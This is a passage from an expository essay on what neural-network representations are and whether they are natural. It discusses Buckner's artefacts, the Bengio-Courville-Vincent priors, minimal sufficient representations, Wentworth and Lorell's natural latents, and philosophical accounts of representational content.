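The philosopher Cameron Buckner connects this debate with adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. The predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, which people can't see, are not natural in Quine's sense, but they could still be real and useful to science. Similarly, many animals have a fourth type of colour receptor, and a bird watching a mating display may clearly see a real contrast in plumage that looks dull to us.

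A pattern can also predict well without belonging to the thing it predicts. Buckner calls such a pattern an artefact, which arises from the way an instrument processes its input. A lens flare, for example, indicates where the light in a scene comes from but is not part of the scene. While living in Germany, Buckner used to get visual migraines when he cycled through one forest on sunny days. He thinks light flickering through the trees triggered them. They happened nowhere else during his stay, so they predicted the forest perfectly even though they were not a feature of it.

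Accuracy therefore can't separate real patterns from artefacts, and Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of how networks produce artefacts. He suggests three ways to work towards one:

1. Find out which design choices produce which features. Early image generators left faint checkerboards in their pictures until researchers traced these to the step size in one operation.
2. See whether very different methods find the same feature.
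3. Intervene. Medicine for the migraine would change nothing in the forest. But if acting on a pattern that a network found in a protein changed how the protein folds, the pattern would probably be real.

Comparing methods is a test for convergence, but Buckner notes that we don't know which choices to vary unless we know which ones create artefacts. Different methods may also produce the same artefact, just as cameras of every make produce lens flares.

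Buckner also concedes that "artefact" is hard to define, because it depends on a purpose. For example, the director J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his *Star Trek* films. So Buckner doesn't define naturalness, but his argument limits what the perturbation test can show. A network that fails the test may be using a real pattern that we can't see or an artefact of its own processing, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

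### Ten assumptions from 2013

Engineers needed something they could train for. In a 2013 review of representation learning, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent listed ten general priors, assumptions about the world that should help with many different tasks:

1. Smoothness: similar inputs usually call for similar outputs.
2. Multiple factors: several factors generate the data, and what a learner finds out about one holds for many settings of the others.
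3. Hierarchy: abstract concepts build on simpler ones.
4. Semi-supervised learning: factors that explain the inputs also help to predict the labels.
5. Shared factors: different tasks depend on some of the same factors.
6. Manifolds: the data lie close to a region with far fewer dimensions than the input.
7. Natural clustering: different categories occupy separate regions of this kind.
8. Coherence: most factors change slowly from one moment or place to the next.
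9. Sparsity: only a few factors matter for any one input.
10. Simple dependencies: high-level factors are related to each other in simple ways, such as linear ones.

Several of these priors resemble the 2015 tests. If tasks share factors, a representation of those factors should transfer between them. The prior about multiple factors predicts success on new datasets that combine familiar values in new ways, as in Schott and colleagues' composition split. The smoothness prior loosely resembles the perturbation test, although it does not limit how fast the output may change. Sparsity can single out axes, as the canonicality test requires.

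The list falls short of a definition because it doesn't specify how to weigh the priors when they conflict. Sparsity can favour a single direction for "blue triangle", while the prior about multiple factors favours separate directions for "blue" and "triangle". An experimenter can measure how many units are active at once, or how slowly they change during a video, but needs weights to combine ten such scores into a single judgement. The priors are also claims about the world, so they may hold for photographs but not for encrypted files. Locatello and colleagues called for a bias that suits the data, and the list is an informed guess at one.

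### Keeping only what the task needs

Bengio and colleagues recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical, since later tasks may need it. Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto (2018) instead started from a known task and recommended discarding all information that the task doesn't need.

Their definition uses two measures from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits; a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(x; y) is the number of bits by which learning x reduces the uncertainty about y. Let x be a picture, y its label and z the representation that a network computes from x. The representation is sufficient if I(z; y) = I(x; y), meaning it keeps all the information the picture contains about the label. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other has a lower I(z;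 x).

Suppose three independent, two-valued facts determine each picture: whether it shows a leopard or a sofa, whether the scene is indoors, and whether the object faces left. If both values of each fact are equally likely, a picture contains three bits. For the task of telling leopards from sofas, a representation that records the object and the setting is sufficient and contains two bits. One that records only the object contains one bit and is both sufficient and minimal.

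Achille and Soatto call n a nuisance if it affects the picture but is independent of the label. They proved that every sufficient representation satisfies

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

The two-bit representation can therefore contain at most 2 − 1 = 1 bit about nuisances, and it reaches that limit because it encodes the setting. For the minimal representation, the limit is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. So a network that compresses its input as far as the task allows will ignore every nuisance, even if nobody has listed them. Unlike the 2013 list, this result gives a single criterion.

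However, this definition takes the task as given and doesn't guarantee any of the four properties from 2015. A minimal representation for telling leopards from sofas can't distinguish leather sofas from fabric ones, so it will transfer badly, as some of Kornblith and colleagues' more accurate networks did. If every sofa in the training data is indoors and every leopard outdoors, the setting is no longer a nuisance, and a representation that records only the setting is both sufficient and minimal. That representation will fail on a dataset with outdoor sofas.

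A minimal sufficient representation can also fail the perturbation test. In the earlier example of a picture made of two numbers, the fragile score x₁ + 125x₂ is the minimal sufficient representation if the numbers vary independently within each class, because it keeps exactly the picture's information about the class. Minimality also doesn't single out one canonical representation, because an invertible recoding of z changes neither I(z; y) nor I(z; x).

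The definition is also difficult to check in a real network. Mutual information is hard to estimate when x and z consist of thousands of numbers. If a network has no noise and never gives two pictures the same values, z also retains all the information about x, even if no later layer could use it, so I(z; x) is as high as it can be. Researchers therefore have to add noise or limit the precision before they can look for compression, and the result depends on how they do so.

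### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, doesn't require a task. It starts from the idea that only a small part of the information about most systems matters far away from them. To predict a planet's path, an astronomer needs the mass and position of its star but not the motion of every atom inside it. According to the hypothesis, summaries like these are the concepts people typically use, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones.

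Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They agree on a way to divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. The answer depends on two conditions:

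1. Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so everything that links the two parts goes through the latent.
2. Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to determine the latent.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk give us no further information about those in a distant one.

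The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Bob's latent is then guaranteed to determine Alice's if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, she can read it from either part, so it belongs to what the parts have in common. Everything they have in common goes through Bob's latent, which must therefore determine hers. Conversely, suppose the guarantee holds. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, and it therefore satisfies redundancy.

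Suppose a, b and c are three independent coin flips, X₁ consists of c and a, and X₂ consists of c and b. The shared bit c is a natural latent. If Alice uses c and Bob uses the pair (c, a), which also mediates between X₁ and X₂, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. If Bob instead used a natural latent, each latent would be a function of the other.

### Two runs of coin flips

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in mediation by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those under exact independence. They measure the error in redundancy by the latent's remaining entropy given only one part. If one latent mediates with error ε_med and another is redundant with error at most ε_red, the entropy of the redundant latent given the mediating one is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small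 errors in the translation.

Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Before the first flip, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The two runs are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them with no error. For the redundant variable they use the first run's median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The second run nearly always has the same median. A run of this length gives the bias to within about 0.03, so there is real doubt about the median only if the bias is that close to one half, which has a probability of about 6%. Seeing only the second run leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first run's median. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves this.

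A coin's bias looks like an approximate natural latent for two runs of flips, since either run gives almost the same estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell make this argument informally for a die rolled 1,000 times, treating the first and last 500 rolls as the two parts. But a run of flips leaves the later decimal places of the bias unknown, so the exact bias does not satisfy their entropy condition. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would largely repair redundancy but weaken mediation somewhat, because the runs would still share information about where the bias lies within the rounding interval. The median is an extreme case of such rounding, since it shows only whether heads or tails came up more often. If we know only that heads did, the bias could be 55% or 95%, and the first run still helps a great deal in predicting the second.

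### What the theorem takes for granted

Agreement on predictions is a strong assumption. Someone who expects emeralds found after 2050 to be blue makes different predictions from someone who expects green ones, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For it to apply, the agents must already have resolved Goodman's riddle in the same way.

Which latents are natural also depends on how the data are divided into parts. If the four bits c, a, c and b from the earlier example are divided so that one part holds both copies of c and the other holds a and b, the parts are independent. The only natural latent is then a constant, so c is no longer natural.

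Many divisions have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines on its own. Suppose X₁ is a coin flip and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. A constant latent doesn't account for the 0.53 bits of information they share, while using X₁ itself leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty for someone who sees only X₂. A natural latent can also be large. If the two parts are identical copies of an encyclopaedia, it is the whole text. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the hypothesis's claim that the world contains compact abstractions, or that people use them.

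The dataset test is the 2015 test that natural latents come closest to implying. If the two parts are two collections of photographs of the same thing, redundancy means that one can read the latent from either collection. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a domain outside the original observations. Redundancy also protects against some changes to the input. If each small patch of a picture reveals a bicycle's colour, altering one patch won't hide it, but an adversarial perturbation alters all the patches slightly at once. Canonicality doesn't follow either, because any invertible function of a natural latent is also natural. Temperature and its cube would be equally good, so the latent is less precisely determined than in the theorems on classifiers, where the remaining freedom is a linear map.

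Wentworth and Lorell's only numerical calculation is for the coin. To test a network, one could split photographs into halves and check whether an ordinary readout can recover the same feature from each half. Mediation would be much harder to check, since the experimenter would have to show that the halves have nothing in common beyond that feature.

In the LessWrong discussion *natural latents the concepts*, a commenter worried that an account that begins with "dogs are things" and works backwards is circular, because it assumes the concepts it was meant to explain. The commenter preferred the way thermodynamics developed, from the observation that heat moves things to the concept of entropy, but doubted that anyone can entirely avoid using their own concepts. The theorem is stated without familiar concepts, so the worry applies less to the mathematics than to its use, where somebody must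 choose the parts.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a directory entry on this field, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work in it. It also lists other formal approaches, including Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation".

### What a representation is about

Even if every network had the same representation, we could still ask what it represents. Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren (2026) raise this problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They accept the engineer's use of "representation" for whatever a network computes internally, but they object to inferring from similar representations that networks represent the structure of reality.

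They rely on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse caused a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog, or horse in bad light", and there was no mistake. It is also unclear why the state should represent the dog rather than the light the dog reflects.

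The unit for spots in the leopard-and-sofa network raises the same question. Its response to a leopard-print sofa is an error if it represents leopards, but correct if it represents spotted surfaces, in which case only the readout is wrong. In 2015, commenters disagreed about whether such a network had broken down, and that disagreement can't be resolved from the activations alone. Finding the same unit in a hundred other networks wouldn't help, because each of them would respond to the sofa too. Landau and Keren conclude that the measured agreement is compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

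Teleosemantic theories explain representation by function, so that a state represents what evolution selected it to indicate. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment challenges this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person, whose brain states have no evolutionary history and so, on this theory, no content. Language models have no such history either, so Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from feedback can also give a state its function, and what the rest of the system does with that state matters too.

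A unit's function narrows down what it represents, but not always to one thing. In the small network, the readout uses the unit to raise the leopard score, and training preserved the unit because that worked, so "leopard" is a reasonable candidate. But if everything spotted in the training photographs was a leopard, "spotted surface" explains the network's success just as well.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is more doubtful about hidden layers. In a simple regression, nearly every variable stands for something people can observe. By contrast, physicists have simulated fluids with points on a grid, which can reproduce large-scale flows even though real fluids contain no grid. Duede thinks trained networks resemble the grid models. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but he finds no general reason to believe their units or layers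 do. Because this judgement is about networks in general, evidence could still show that particular units represent something.

Interventions are the obvious source of such evidence, but Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm can be matched to a network if the maps between them are unrestricted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) leans towards accepting this consequence. It argues that if a translation lets researchers control a network in the way an algorithm predicts, it is hard to imagine what more they could ask of an explanation of one precisely defined behaviour. However, researchers may also want to know what the network will do next. An algorithm that explains the behaviour should lead them to expect sensible results on a new version of the task, and Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map failed this check.
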